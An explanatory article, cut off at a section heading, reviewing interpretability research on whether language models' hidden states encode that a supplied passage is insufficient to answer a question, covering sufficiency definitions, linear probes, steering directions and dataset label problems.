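# Whether AI Models Internally Represent That the Evidence in Front of Them Is Insufficient

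## What would it mean for a model to represent that its evidence is insufficient?

A large language model often receives a question together with material to answer it from: a passage that a search engine returned, a photograph, or the output of a tool. Fetching passages and giving them to the model with the question is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When the material does not contain the answer, models frequently answer anyway, and some of those answers are made up. Researchers have examined the numbers a model computes while producing its reply to find out whether they contain a sign that the answer is missing, even when the reply does not. Whether they have found such a sign depends a good deal on what they were looking for, and researchers disagree about that.

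Suppose we ask two models, "In which city was the physicist Lise Meitner born?" The answer is Vienna. The larger model learned this in training and can answer without a passage, but the smaller one did not learn it. We test each model with two passages, one at a time. The first reads, "Meitner, who was born in Vienna, moved to Berlin in 1907." The second reads, "Meitner studied physics at the University of Vienna and moved to Berlin in 1907."

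With the birth passage, both models should answer "Vienna". The small model gets the answer from the passage, and the large model also remembers it. With the university passage, the large model can still answer "Vienna" from memory, but the small model doesn't remember the answer and can't read it in the passage. It may decline, or answer "Berlin" because that is a city the passage mentions, or correctly guess "Vienna" because people often study where they grew up.

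Whether the evidence is sufficient is a separate matter from whether the model already knows the answer, whether its reply is correct, and whether it abstains, meaning declines to answer. Sufficiency depends on the question and the passage, so it is the same for both models. What a model can recall from its trained weights is usually called parametric knowledge. Whether that knowledge includes the answer depends on the question and the model, so swapping the passage does not change it. Correctness depends on the reply and the world. Abstention is a behavior, and an overly cautious model may abstain even when it is given the birth passage.

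Correctness is the property most easily mistaken for support by evidence. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) measured how far the two differ in a pair of models that could call tools to look things up. Each prompt fitted two hidden worlds that the model could not tell apart, one in which a given answer was right and one in which it was wrong. In 64 cases that called for evidence, the models gave 21 unsupported answers as if they had established them. Ten were wrong. The other eleven were right by accident, so a score based only on correctness would have counted them as successes.

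Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, set out the same four cases formally. They count a question as within the model's own knowledge if the model answers it correctly with no passage, and as within the reach of retrieval if some fetched passage contains the right answer. They want the model to reply "I don't know" only when neither holds. In that case they train it away from even the correct answer, because rewarding an answer it has no support for may encourage speculation. So the small model's lucky "Vienna" counts against it, while the large model's "Vienna" from memory is what they want. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, scored more strictly. If the paragraph does not settle the question, any reply other than abstention earns zero, so both models fail. Both rules are defensible, since a general assistant should use what it knows, but a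 system that summarises a patient's file should not fill gaps from memory. However, a researcher who uses one rule to decide whether a model should have abstained and the other to decide whether it knew the evidence was missing will get confused results.

Measuring a model's knowledge is harder than the example suggests. The standard method is a closed-book test, in which the researcher asks the question without providing evidence. Sun and colleagues sampled several closed-book answers and counted a question as known if the share of correct answers passed a threshold. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes what a model gets right under every phrasing tried from what it gets right under at least one, and the second set is larger. A model that fails on "In which city was Meitner born?" might succeed on "Meitner's birthplace was". *Toward Robust RALMs*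 (2024), on retrieval-augmented models, measures the share of questions a model answers correctly when none of the top five retrieved documents contains the answer. It treats a higher share as a sign of more parametric knowledge, so the small model's lucky guess would count as knowledge.

### Two definitions of sufficiency

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely useful definition. A question has sufficient context if and only if there is a plausible answer to it given the information in the context. A plausible answer here is one of the right kind, so an answer to a question about a birthplace has to be a place. The definition doesn't require a reference answer, unlike the older test, entailment, which starts from a known answer and checks whether the text supports that answer.

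Joren and colleagues deliberately count context as sufficient if it yields a definite answer, even a false one. The passage "Meitner was born in Graz" is therefore sufficient for the question of where she was born, although she was not born there. They want a label that doesn't depend on the reference answers, which may contain errors, and that a system can compute while it is running, when nobody has the right answer.

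Their definition requires the text to state the connections needed to reach the answer. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not settle where Bob was born, though it would if the text added that all her children were born there. Likewise, a text that names Meitner's university does not settle her birthplace. An ambiguous question can still have sufficient context. If the question is which sport Mia plays, and the text says that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball, the context is sufficient because it has the answer for either Mia. An ambiguous context is insufficient unless the text resolves the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but it would if the text added that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. Contradictory, incomplete and inconclusive passages also count as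 insufficient, so a text that gives Meitner's birthplace as Vienna in one sentence and Graz in the next does not settle the question, even though either city would be plausible on its own.

The example of Ali's train also shows where the definition is imprecise. The text doesn't rule out a railway from Texas to Marseille, so the reader has to know that none exists. Joren and colleagues allow general knowledge of this kind, but they count the text as insufficient if the question needs specialised knowledge that the text lacks. Deciding which knowledge is general and which is specialised takes judgement, and in large experiments another language model usually makes that decision.

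Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, object to any label that attaches to the input alone. The paper introduces SuffiCE, a method for training a model's confidence to follow its evidence, and for that purpose it defines sufficiency by success. Write x for the question plus whatever evidence the model has. Let the model answer x many times, sampling a fresh reply each time, and let a grader mark each reply right or wrong. The sufficiency of x is the probability of a right mark:

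p\*(x) = Pr[a sampled answer to x is correct].

In practice, Li and colleagues sampled ten answers and took the fraction correct, so the result is a matter of degree. In one medical case, a newborn has Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder. From the history alone, one model named the disease in 20% of its samples. Adding the X-ray raised that to 40%, and then adding the biopsy raised it to 100%. The result also depends on the model. Averaged over the same questions and partial evidence, success rates ranged from 25% for a small Qwen model to 43% for the much larger Kimi K2.6.

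The two definitions agree about the birth passage and part company almost everywhere else.

| What the passage gives | Does the model know the birthplace? | Sufficient context (Joren and colleagues) | Expected success rate (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth in Vienna | Yes | Sufficient | Near 1 |
| Birth in Vienna | No | Sufficient | Near 1 |
| University in Vienna | Yes | Insufficient | Near 1 |
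| University in Vienna | No | Insufficient | The share of guesses that land on Vienna |
| Birth in Graz (false) | No | Sufficient | Near 0 |
| Birth in Vienna and in Graz | No | Insufficient | About a half, if the model picks at random |

The success rate is arguably the better target for a system that has to choose between answering and searching further, because it is the chance of being right, but it suits the present question less well. A classifier could predict p\* with some accuracy by recognising famous people and ignoring the passage. It would then have detected something in the model other than a sign that the evidence is insufficient. The success rate also combines luck with knowledge, since a model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time. "Sufficient context" is the better name for the property of the text, and "model-relative sufficiency"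 for the success rate. The two can differ considerably, since the models that Joren and colleagues examined answered correctly in 35–62% of cases with insufficient context.

### What there is to measure inside a model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds one vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state at that layer and position. Each layer adds its components' outputs to the vector it receives, and the running total is called the residual stream.

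Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. Feed-forward blocks work on one token's vector at a time. Attention heads, of which each layer has many, move information between positions. For example, a head working at the token "born" in the question can pick out earlier tokens in the passage and copy information from them. Information from the passage can reach the question only through attention heads, so they must take part in any comparison between the information needed to answer the question and the information in the passage.

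Researchers have to choose which hidden state to examine. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), a study of how models retrieve facts such as a country's continent, used the one at the last token before the reply begins. This is also a natural choice for studying evidence, because the model has by then processed both the question and the passage but has not yet generated any of the answer.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states without changing the model. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score, w·h + b. To build one for the Meitner problem, the researcher would collect thousands of questions with sufficient and insufficient passages, record h for each, fit w and b on some of the questions, and test the probe on the rest. If a probe does well, researchers usually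 infer that the model has learned information relevant to the property, according to *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

A simpler method that does much the same thing as a probe is to subtract the average hidden state of the sufficient cases from that of the insufficient cases. The difference d is a direction in activation space, and a new case's score is how far its hidden state lies along d. This difference-in-means direction has no weights to tune, so it is less prone to fitting accidents of the training set. When such a direction or a probe separates insufficient from sufficient inputs, the pattern it has found is an insufficiency signal.

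Researchers can also use a direction to steer the model, by adding a multiple of d to the hidden state as the model runs (h + αd) or removing the part of h that lies along d, and then observing the output. Suppose a researcher adds the insufficiency direction while the small model processes the birth passage, and the model now declines to answer. The direction then has some causal effect on abstention, but it may not represent missing evidence, because a direction that represented only "decline politely" would produce the same reply.

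Most results are reported as an AUROC. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which looked for signs of coming errors in hidden states, explains AUROC as how often the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. For evidence, the pair is a sufficient case and an insufficient case. With a hundred of each there are ten thousand pairs, and an AUROC of 0.80 means the score puts eight thousand of them in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.0.

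A probe's score depends heavily on which pairs it is tested on. If a researcher pools all questions, the probe can score well by recognising hard ones, but this doesn't help when each pair is the same question under two conditions. In the *Operational Proto-Introspection* experiments, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they could still be used to distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

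### Decodable, distinct, used

When people write that a model "represents" or "knows" that its evidence is insufficient, they may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the one before.

In the weakest sense, a model represents that its evidence is insufficient if a probe on its activations can separate insufficient from sufficient cases on questions the probe has not seen. This is worth establishing, but it is an easy test to pass, because the hidden state is computed from the input, and the input already determines, for example, whether the passage gives a birthplace. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes the extreme case of a system that gives every sentence its own serial number. In the strict sense of information theory, the serial numbers carry exactly as much information about any property as the sentences themselves. A successful linear probe also shows that the model has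 put the information into a form that a very simple classifier can use.

The middle claim is that the signal is distinct, meaning that it is about the evidence and can be separated both from what the model already knows and from whether its answer will be right. In the Meitner example, a distinct signal would be high for the university passage and low for the birth passage in both the large and the small model. A signal that is high only when the small model has the university passage may only predict error.

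Ordinary test data hardly distinguish these possibilities. Sun and colleagues sorted 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, by whether the model LLaMA-2-7B knew the answer and whether three retrieved passages contained it. The passages lacked the answer to 1,281 questions, and the model knew the answer to just 40 of those. For the other 97%, "the evidence is missing" and "the model does not know" are both true, so a probe trained on such questions could be detecting either. Questions where the model knows an answer that the passages lack are more common in some other tests. For the larger LLaMA-2-13B, they make up 1,978 of about 11,100 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Testing the middle claim requires deliberately seeking out such questions.

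The wording of the prompt could also explain a probe's success. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes how, if a test mixes easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training ended, a probe for "will answer correctly" may only be detecting that the question mentions 2025. Its remedy is to train a second classifier on plain features of the prompt, such as year, length and keywords, and to count only the amount by which the probe outperforms that classifier as evidence about the hidden state. *Conditional probing* had proposed a general form of the same idea, which measures the usable information a representation adds to a stated baseline.

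The strongest claim is that the model uses the signal. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies three criteria from philosophical work on mental representation to language models. These require that the activations carry information about the property, that the system use that information to perform its task, and that the activations be able to misrepresent the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a similar account and illustrates it with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. It represents the streets because its owner uses it to navigate, but it doesn't represent the ink because the owner does nothing with that information. If the owner could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, its information about the streets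 would not be available for use in the relevant way.

Neural networks can encode information that they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on tasks for which a certain property of the input was irrelevant, and probes could still recover the property from the hidden states, even when it was distributed as random noise. To show that a model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene. *From Parameters to Answers* did so for facts about countries by deleting candidate directions from the hidden state and checking whether the answer and the later layers changed.

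A model could use an insufficiency signal to abstain, hedge or request a search. It could also use the signal, less visibly, to switch from looking for the answer in the text to recalling it from memory. The large model has to make this switch when given the university passage, and a signal that the passage doesn't give a birthplace could drive it even though the model never declines to answer. A test that counts only refusals would miss this use of the signal.

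Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation, matters here because the same wrong reply can have two causes. When the small model reads the university passage and answers "Berlin", its activations may have registered that the evidence was insufficient without this affecting the reply. Or they may not have registered it, because the passage mentioned a city that was a plausible enough answer. These failures, one of use and the other of detection, need different fixes.

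### The texts that recur

Most experiments on text draw on three datasets. Their labels, usually called answerability labels, mark whether the supplied passage supports an answer. The datasets create examples with missing evidence in importantly different ways.

SQuAD 2.0, the dataset of Rajpurkar and colleagues, keeps the paragraph and changes the question. Crowdworkers read Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. They were told to stay on topic and to make sure the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and, separately, the Bald Eagle Protection Act; the question asks for the name of the treaty. The Meitner question with the university passage works the same way. In a hand check of 100 such questions, 93 were unanswerable. In half of the 100, the mismatch with the paragraph came from an added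 negation, an antonym, or a swapped name, number or date. The questions themselves therefore differ between the answerable and unanswerable cases, so a probe might learn to recognize how trick questions are worded rather than whether the evidence is insufficient.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced 113,000 questions that require facts from more than one document. *Hierarchical Graph Network for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2019) describes the version that most studies use, in which each question comes with two paragraphs that contain the needed facts and eight distractor paragraphs on related topics. Removing one of the two needed paragraphs leaves the same question with insufficient evidence.

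Deleting a supporting paragraph does not always remove the answer, though. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a HotpotQA question about the satirical novel for which whoever wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known. The reader is supposed to find out first that Kurt Vonnegut wrote it, but a model can skip that step because only one person in the paragraphs is known for a satirical novel. If the paragraph on authorship is deleted, the context is insufficient by the strict definition because nothing links Vonnegut to the book, but the model's success rate may barely change.

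Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue, a set of about 25,000 questions, by chaining two to four simpler questions and filtering out chains in which a model could skip a link. They then made an unanswerable twin of each question by picking one link and keeping its answer out of all twenty paragraphs. Because the question is worded identically in both versions and the context changes only slightly, these pairs are the cleanest of the three for testing whether a signal follows the evidence. It still matters which paragraph is missing. In Li and colleagues' experiments on three-step chains, a model given the paragraphs for the first two steps but not the last succeeded 6% of the time.

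The labels are also open to dispute. One of MuSiQue's authors checked 50 items by hand and agreed with the answerability label on 45. But when Joren and colleagues ran an automatic rater on a sample from the answerable half of MuSiQue, it rated the context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. Either the rater requires links that a human reader would supply without noticing, or many questions in the "answerable" half can't be answered from their paragraphs. A probe trained on one set of labels would be marked wrong on a large share of cases under the other.

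## Can insufficient evidence be detected in a language model's hidden states?

Insufficient evidence can be detected, at least in the weakest of the three senses. Three research groups have found classifiers or directions that separate sufficient from insufficient evidence on questions outside the training data, with scores well above chance. How much of the separation comes from the evidence is less clear, because each group's way of producing insufficient cases also introduced another difference that the classifier could use.

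### The first result

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model that is making up an answer encodes that the passage doesn't contain one. They tested three instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion), on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. Annotators had marked the paragraph that answers each question in Natural Questions, so to create unanswerable cases, Slobodkin and colleagues gave the model a different paragraph from the same article, the one closest in meaning to the question. For MuSiQue, they also used similar-looking paragraphs in place of missing supporting paragraphs.

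They treated each abstention as a prediction that the question was unanswerable, and scored the predictions by F1. This combines precision P, the share of flagged cases that really are unanswerable, with recall R, the share of unanswerable cases that the method flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

When the prompt just asked for an answer, the models rarely abstained, and F1 ranged from 5.7 to 46.3 out of 100 over the nine combinations of model and dataset. When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, the range rose to 54.1 to 92.3. The hint also lowered F1 on the answerable questions by 8.3% on average.

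For the probe, they took 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples from a dataset, recorded the last-layer hidden state at the first token of the model's reply, and fitted a logistic regression, which is a linear probe whose score is converted to a probability. Without the hint, the probes reached an F1 of 75.5–90.4. Adding the hint hardly changed this. For Flan-T5 on SQuAD, the probe scored 89.9 without the hint and 89.4 with it, while the model's own abstention score went from 37.3 to 91.5. So the hint mostly changed what the model did with information that was already in its hidden states. (OPT-IML on MuSiQue is an exception, as its probe improved from 75.5 to 84.9.)

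A probe on the last layer probably does more than read off the reply that the model is about to give. Without the hint, Flan-UL2 almost never abstained on MuSiQue and got an F1 of 6.8, but the probe on the same hidden states got 78.3.

The baseline is less convincing. Slobodkin and colleagues compared their probes with probes on the embedding layer, which had F1 scores between 15.1 and 48.4. But the embedding layer holds one fixed vector for each word piece, whatever surrounds it, so a probe there has practically no access to the passage or the question. The last-layer probe could beat this baseline by relying on the wording of the question. Calling every question unanswerable would be a stronger baseline, with an F1 of 67 on the SQuAD test set, 57 on MuSiQue and 82 on Natural Questions, where 69% of the test questions are unanswerable. The SQuAD and MuSiQue results are solid by this standard,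 but the 85.5–87.3 on Natural Questions is hard to interpret without separate figures for precision and recall.

Two further findings suggest that the signal the probes detected is not specific to one dataset. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on the others, though less well. When Slobodkin and colleagues compressed the hidden states to three dimensions and plotted them, the unanswerable questions that a model had answered formed a separate group between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones on which it had abstained. They interpreted this middle position as a sign of uncertainty.

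They also tested whether the model uses the signal. They used concept erasure, which makes the smallest change to a set of hidden states that leaves no linear classifier able to recover a given property. When they erased answerability from Flan-UL2's hidden states on SQuAD, as the model produced the first token of its reply, abstention F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The model's replies were generated with beam search, which keeps several candidates and outputs the most probable. When a question counted as recognised as unanswerable if any of the three candidates was an abstention, F1 fell more, from 65.4 to 32.7. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions fell from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the erasure also harmed performance more generally, but much less.

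This is evidence that the model uses the erased information, though only in one model on one dataset. It also doesn't show what that information was. The last layer comes just before the choice of the next word, and a tendency to output the word "unanswerable" is correlated with answerability, so the erasure would have removed that tendency along with anything more abstract.

### Reading until there is enough

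In *Knowing When to Stop*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted a system that stops feeding text to a model once the model has what it needs to answer a question. If the answer is in the first third of a document, for example, processing the rest is a waste. They therefore had to detect, partway through a document, whether the model had already read enough.

They cut the document into ten chunks of equal length and give the model growing prefixes, first the opening 10% of the text, then 20%, and so on. The model keeps its computations for the earlier chunks, so each step costs only the new text. At each step they record the output vector x of every attention head and train a separate probe for each head,

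p(sufficient) = σ(θ·x),

where θ is a list of weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They rank the heads by F1 on held-out data and keep the best five. On these they train eight small classifiers, some linear and some built from decision trees, and average the scores of the best four. When the average passes a threshold τ, the system stops reading and the model answers from what it has. If the average never passes τ, the model reads the whole document.

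Most heads were poor predictors, and the good ones were mainly in the middle layers. Five heads were enough, giving an F1 score of 88.3, compared with 87.3 for ten and 87.9 for twenty.

The six test datasets were SQuAD, Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MuSiQue, a set of questions about code, and a synthetic task of looking up chains of keys and values. For comparison, Xie and colleagues asked each model directly whether the text so far was enough to answer the question. The table gives F1 for detecting sufficient prefixes and, for the shorter documents, the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

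| Model | F1, asking the model | F1, probing its heads | Accuracy, whole text | Accuracy, stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 52.6 | 88.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 69.7 | 89.8 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3 | 87.2 | 44.0 | 46.3 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.1 | 91.1 | 56.1 | 59.5 |

The probes do about equally well at every model size, but the models' own judgements improve steeply with size. The gap between what a probe can extract from the activations and what the model can report is therefore large in the smallest model and only eight points in the largest.

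Stopping early reduced the number of tokens read by a factor of 1.33 on average, to about three quarters of the text, and average accuracy rose from 37.9% to 39.2%. With documents of roughly 10,000 to 40,000 tokens, the factor was 1.27 and accuracy rose from 30.3% to 30.8%. These gains are weak evidence of the detector's quality, because cutting off distracting text can apparently improve accuracy even when the cut is in the wrong place. In the 70-billion-parameter model, nearly all of the improvement was on questions that need several pieces of evidence, where accuracy rose from 37.1% to 43.8%. Stopping when the model's own output indicated that it had read enough brought accuracy on those questions to 48.3%, even though this method had a lower F1 than the detector.

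Xie and colleagues labeled each prefix as sufficient or insufficient using the known position of the gold span, the stretch of text that contains the answer. If the sentence "Meitner, who was born in Vienna" is in the fourth chunk, then the first three prefixes are insufficient and the remaining seven are sufficient. For questions that need several facts, the last of them sets the boundary. Xie and colleagues describe the nearly even spread of gold spans through the documents as a way of keeping the test balanced. It does balance the two classes, but it also makes longer prefixes more likely to be sufficient, whatever they contain.

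We can work out how far this alone would take a classifier. Suppose the gold span is equally likely to be in any of the ten chunks. A prefix of i chunks is then sufficient with probability i/10, and on average 5.5 of the ten prefixes are sufficient. Now take a rule that ignores the text and calls every prefix of four or more chunks sufficient. It flags seven prefixes, of which

(4 + 5 + … + 10) / 10 = 4.9

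are sufficient on average. Its precision is 4.9/7 = 0.70, its recall is 4.9/5.5 = 0.89, and its F1 is 0.78.

So a rule that only measures length would match Qwen2.5-14B's own judgement and come close to the 79.5 scored by a separate 1-billion-parameter model that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned to spot the cutoff. The probes beat the length rule by nine to thirteen points. That margin probably understates what they get from the text, because the documents varied in length. Activations may well encode the number of tokens read so far, but probes can't convert that into the fraction of the document read because they can't detect how much text remains.

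The probes may still be detecting something other than sufficiency. In the longer versions, Xie and colleagues padded each example with other documents from the same dataset. Text that matches the subject of the question is therefore a good clue that the gold document has begun, even if the answer has not yet appeared.

They also plot the classifier's confidence, which rises steadily as the model reads more, and they interpret the rise as useful information building up. But the plot fits either explanation. A perfect detector's confidence would jump from low to high at the gold span, but averaging over questions with evenly spread gold spans would turn the jumps into a smooth rise. A classifier that only counted tokens would produce the same rise. Comparing prefixes of equal length, with and without the gold span, would distinguish the two.

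The labels also treat sufficiency as a property of the document that is the same for every model, which is closer to Joren and colleagues' definition than to the success rate. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that models may need different amounts of text. When they gave two models a series of worked examples of a classification task, the 14-billion-parameter model reached its peak confidence after some of them, while an 8-billion-parameter model needed nearly all of them. The signal affects what happens in these experiments through the external stopping rule, so the results don't show that the model would use it unaided.

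### A single direction

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) looked for one vector that would both detect unanswerable questions and control whether the model abstains. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT on SQuAD 2.0, on Slobodkin and colleagues' versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue, and on RepLiQA. RepLiQA asks about documents that people wrote for the dataset and that are not on the web, so a model can't answer from memory. Each dataset supplied 4,000 examples, half of them unanswerable. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer.

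Chat models wrap the user's message in a fixed template, and a few template tokens come between the end of the message and the start of the reply. At every layer and each of these positions, Lavi and colleagues computed the difference-in-means direction from answerable to unanswerable inputs, which gave one candidate for each combination of layer and position. To choose among them, they added each candidate to the hidden state at its own layer and position, on a separate validation set, and measured how much more likely the model became to begin its reply with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". If P is the probability of that token, the steering score is

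ψ = average over the validation inputs of [log P − log(1 − P)].

They kept the direction v with the highest ψ. A new input's unanswerability score is how far its hidden state h lies along v,

φ = h · v / |v|,

and the method calls the input unanswerable if φ is above a threshold τ. They set τ on the validation set at the value that minimises √((1 − TPR)² + FPR²), where TPR is the share of unanswerable questions that the method flags and FPR is the share of answerable questions that it flags by mistake.

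For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the hidden states, following Slobodkin and colleagues. The next table shows the results when the training and test questions come from the same dataset, with Llama's figure before Gemma's. F1 is now the average of the two classes' scores, so random guessing scores about 50.

| Dataset | F1, direction | F1, trained classifier | Unanswerable questions the direction flags | Unanswerable questions on which the model abstains |
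|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.7 / 84.2 | 83.6 / 85.9 | 80% / 82% | 57% / 65% |
| RepLiQA | 96.4 / 89.0 | 98.1 / 98.0 | 96% / 91% | 42% / 33% |
| Natural Questions | 78.6 / 80.6 | 81.4 / 83.2 | 80% / 83% | 64% / 79% |
| MuSiQue | 77.1 / 75.9 | 83.0 / 83.8 | 78% / 72% | 89% / 82% |

The gap between detection and abstention is most striking on RepLiQA. In Llama, the direction flagged 96% of the unanswerable questions, but the model abstained on only 42%, despite an explicit instruction to abstain. So Llama answered at least 54% of the unanswerable questions even though the direction flagged them. The models have no memory of RepLiQA's documents, so the score can't be tracking which answers they had already learned. On MuSiQue, by contrast, the models abstained on more of the unanswerable questions than the direction flagged.

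The trained classifier performs best on every dataset when it is tested on the same dataset it was trained on, but the direction transfers better to new datasets. With its threshold unchanged, the direction's recall on unanswerable questions fell by an average of 7.4 percentage points on a new dataset, compared with 30.2 points for the classifier.

These figures make the direction look better than it is, because recall on unanswerable questions doesn't count false alarms. Llama's SQuAD direction caught 97.9% of the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue, but it also flagged 84% of the answerable ones. The gap between the direction and the classifier is narrower on F1, which counts both misses and false alarms. The direction averages about 71 and the classifier about 67 across all 24 transfers that Lavi and colleagues published. The direction transferred better to SQuAD, RepLiQA and Natural Questions,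 but the classifier did better on MuSiQue, by 8.4 to 12.2 points.

The trouble with MuSiQue came mainly from the threshold, τ. When Lavi and colleagues kept each direction and reset only τ, using labelled examples from the new dataset, average F1 came within 2.6 points of that of directions derived on that dataset. The F1 of Llama's SQuAD direction on MuSiQue rose from 48.6 to 77.0. When the MuSiQue direction was applied to SQuAD, recall on unanswerable questions rose from 18.5% to 78.1%. The directions had already ranked the questions reasonably well, but the scores for a whole dataset were shifted, so an answerable MuSiQue question scored about as high as an unanswerable SQuAD question. This shift may partly reflect real differences in the passages, since Joren and colleagues' automatic rater also labelled the context insufficient for more than half of the questions sampled from MuSiQue's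 answerable half.

The shift matters for anyone who wants to use φ on a mixture of questions, with no labelled set for resetting the threshold. It also makes the comparison with the classifier less clear, because the published figures use a reset threshold for the direction only. A logistic regression has a constant term that can be wrong for a new dataset in the same way, which may explain some of the classifier's lost recall.

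Lavi and colleagues also tested the directions on two other kinds of dataset. SelfAware includes questions with no definite answer, for example because they are subjective or because scientists disagree. With the threshold reset, F1 on SelfAware was between 71 and 79. On CREPE, a set of questions that presuppose something false, it was between 59 and 62. They rightly present these results as a sign of generality. But SelfAware questions come with no passage, so a direction that detects them can't be specific to missing evidence. It looks more like a general signal that no answer is available, which supports the claim that the property is decodable but weakens the claim that it is distinct.

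### What steering adds

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Lavi and colleagues added it to the hidden state at increasing strengths and counted abstentions. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it at the same strength reduced these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. With the same prompt but no steering, the models abstained on about 64% of unanswerable test questions, so subtraction made them answer most of the questions they would otherwise have abstained on.

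This is less surprising than it sounds, because Lavi and colleagues had picked the candidate vector that did most to make the model say "unanswerable", and they measured the steering on the same validation examples they had used to pick it. A direction that simply represented declining would also produce the 95.2%, since the passages for those questions contained the answers. A graded tendency to abstain, often too weak to change the reply, would also explain why the direction flags RepLiQA questions that the model answers anyway, and why Slobodkin and colleagues found their answered-but-unanswerable group in the middle.

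The near-total control may also depend on the prompt. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, steered Mistral-7B, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on pairs of SQuAD questions that share a passage. Without steering, each model abstained on four or fewer of about 50 unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, adding an unanswerability direction raised the abstention rate by only 4 to 24 percentage points more than adding a random direction of the same size. They also found that degenerate output can be miscounted as abstention. At the highest strength, excluding it reduced the effect in Mistral from 34 points to 4. In Lavi and colleagues' experiments, the prompt had already offered the model the word "unanswerable", so the direction only had to make an available reply more likely. Models that rarely abstain without steering have much less of a tendency for the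 direction to strengthen.

### Wrong labels

Some of the detector's apparent errors are due to wrong labels in the datasets. Lavi and colleagues reviewed 100 questions counted as misclassified by the direction, 50 from SQuAD and 50 from Natural Questions. The direction was wrong on 53 of them, and the label was wrong on 26. For example, one passage describes the ileum as the third and final part of the small intestine, but the dataset lists "Where is the ileum located in the body?" as unanswerable.

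The other 21 were debatable. In twelve, the passage contained the answer but did not connect it to the question. For example, a paragraph may list the Speaker and the party leaders as people who get special offices without saying that these are the top leadership positions in the House. Six had confusing grammar or spelling, such as a question about a "MAC agent" when the passage mentions an MCA agent. Three needed the article's title, which the model had not received.

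Of the 26 wrong labels, 18 were in Natural Questions. This is expected, because Slobodkin and colleagues built the unanswerable half by pairing each question with the paragraph closest to it in meaning, and that paragraph will sometimes answer the question even if no annotator marked it. The 26% is a share of the errors, so the share of wrong labels in the datasets as a whole could be much lower. Even so, the direction gets roughly a fifth of Natural Questions wrong, and if about a third of those errors are bad labels, its true accuracy could be seven or eight points higher than reported. The real correction is likely to be smaller, because Lavi and colleagues did not check the labels of the questions the direction got right, and some of those are presumably wrong too.

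### Where the signal is

The three main studies measured different parts of the model. Slobodkin and colleagues read the last layer at the first token of the reply. Their only other measurement was at the embedding layer, so their results don't show where in between the signal arises. Lavi and colleagues searched every layer at the last few tokens of the prompt and found the best direction close to the middle layer each time. In Llama it was at layer 16 of 32, at the last token, for all four datasets. In Gemma it was at layer 26 or 27 of 48. Adding a second direction from another layer and position improved the average F1 by less than a point. Xie and colleagues examined individual attention heads, and the best ones were also mainly in the middle layers, although the pattern was more scattered in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in Qwen2.5-14B.

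The two searches used different criteria, so their agreement on middle layers is less likely to come from either method's bias. Lavi and colleagues' search favours places where a push changes the output, which counts against late layers because few layers remain to act on the change. Xie and colleagues ranked heads only by how well a probe could read them. This agreement doesn't show that they found the same thing. Heads write to the residual stream, so the heads that Xie and colleagues identified could produce a direction like Lavi and colleagues', but the two studies have no model in common.

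The three studies cover nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. All have openly available weights, which the method requires, and all are far less capable than the strongest current systems. The steering and erasure results come only from Flan-UL2, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, so the evidence that models use the signal covers fewer models than the evidence that it can be read.

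## Is the signal about the evidence or about what the model already knows?

A probe that identifies unanswerable questions may be detecting that the passage lacks the needed information, or something that usually accompanies this, such as an unfamiliar topic, a hard question or an error the model is about to make. Lavi and colleagues' direction also flags many questions that come with no passage, so it must partly track something other than missing information in the passage.

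Knowing what the alternatives look like inside a model helps separate these possibilities. The best-studied alternative is that the model doesn't know a fact.

### How a model registers that it does not know something

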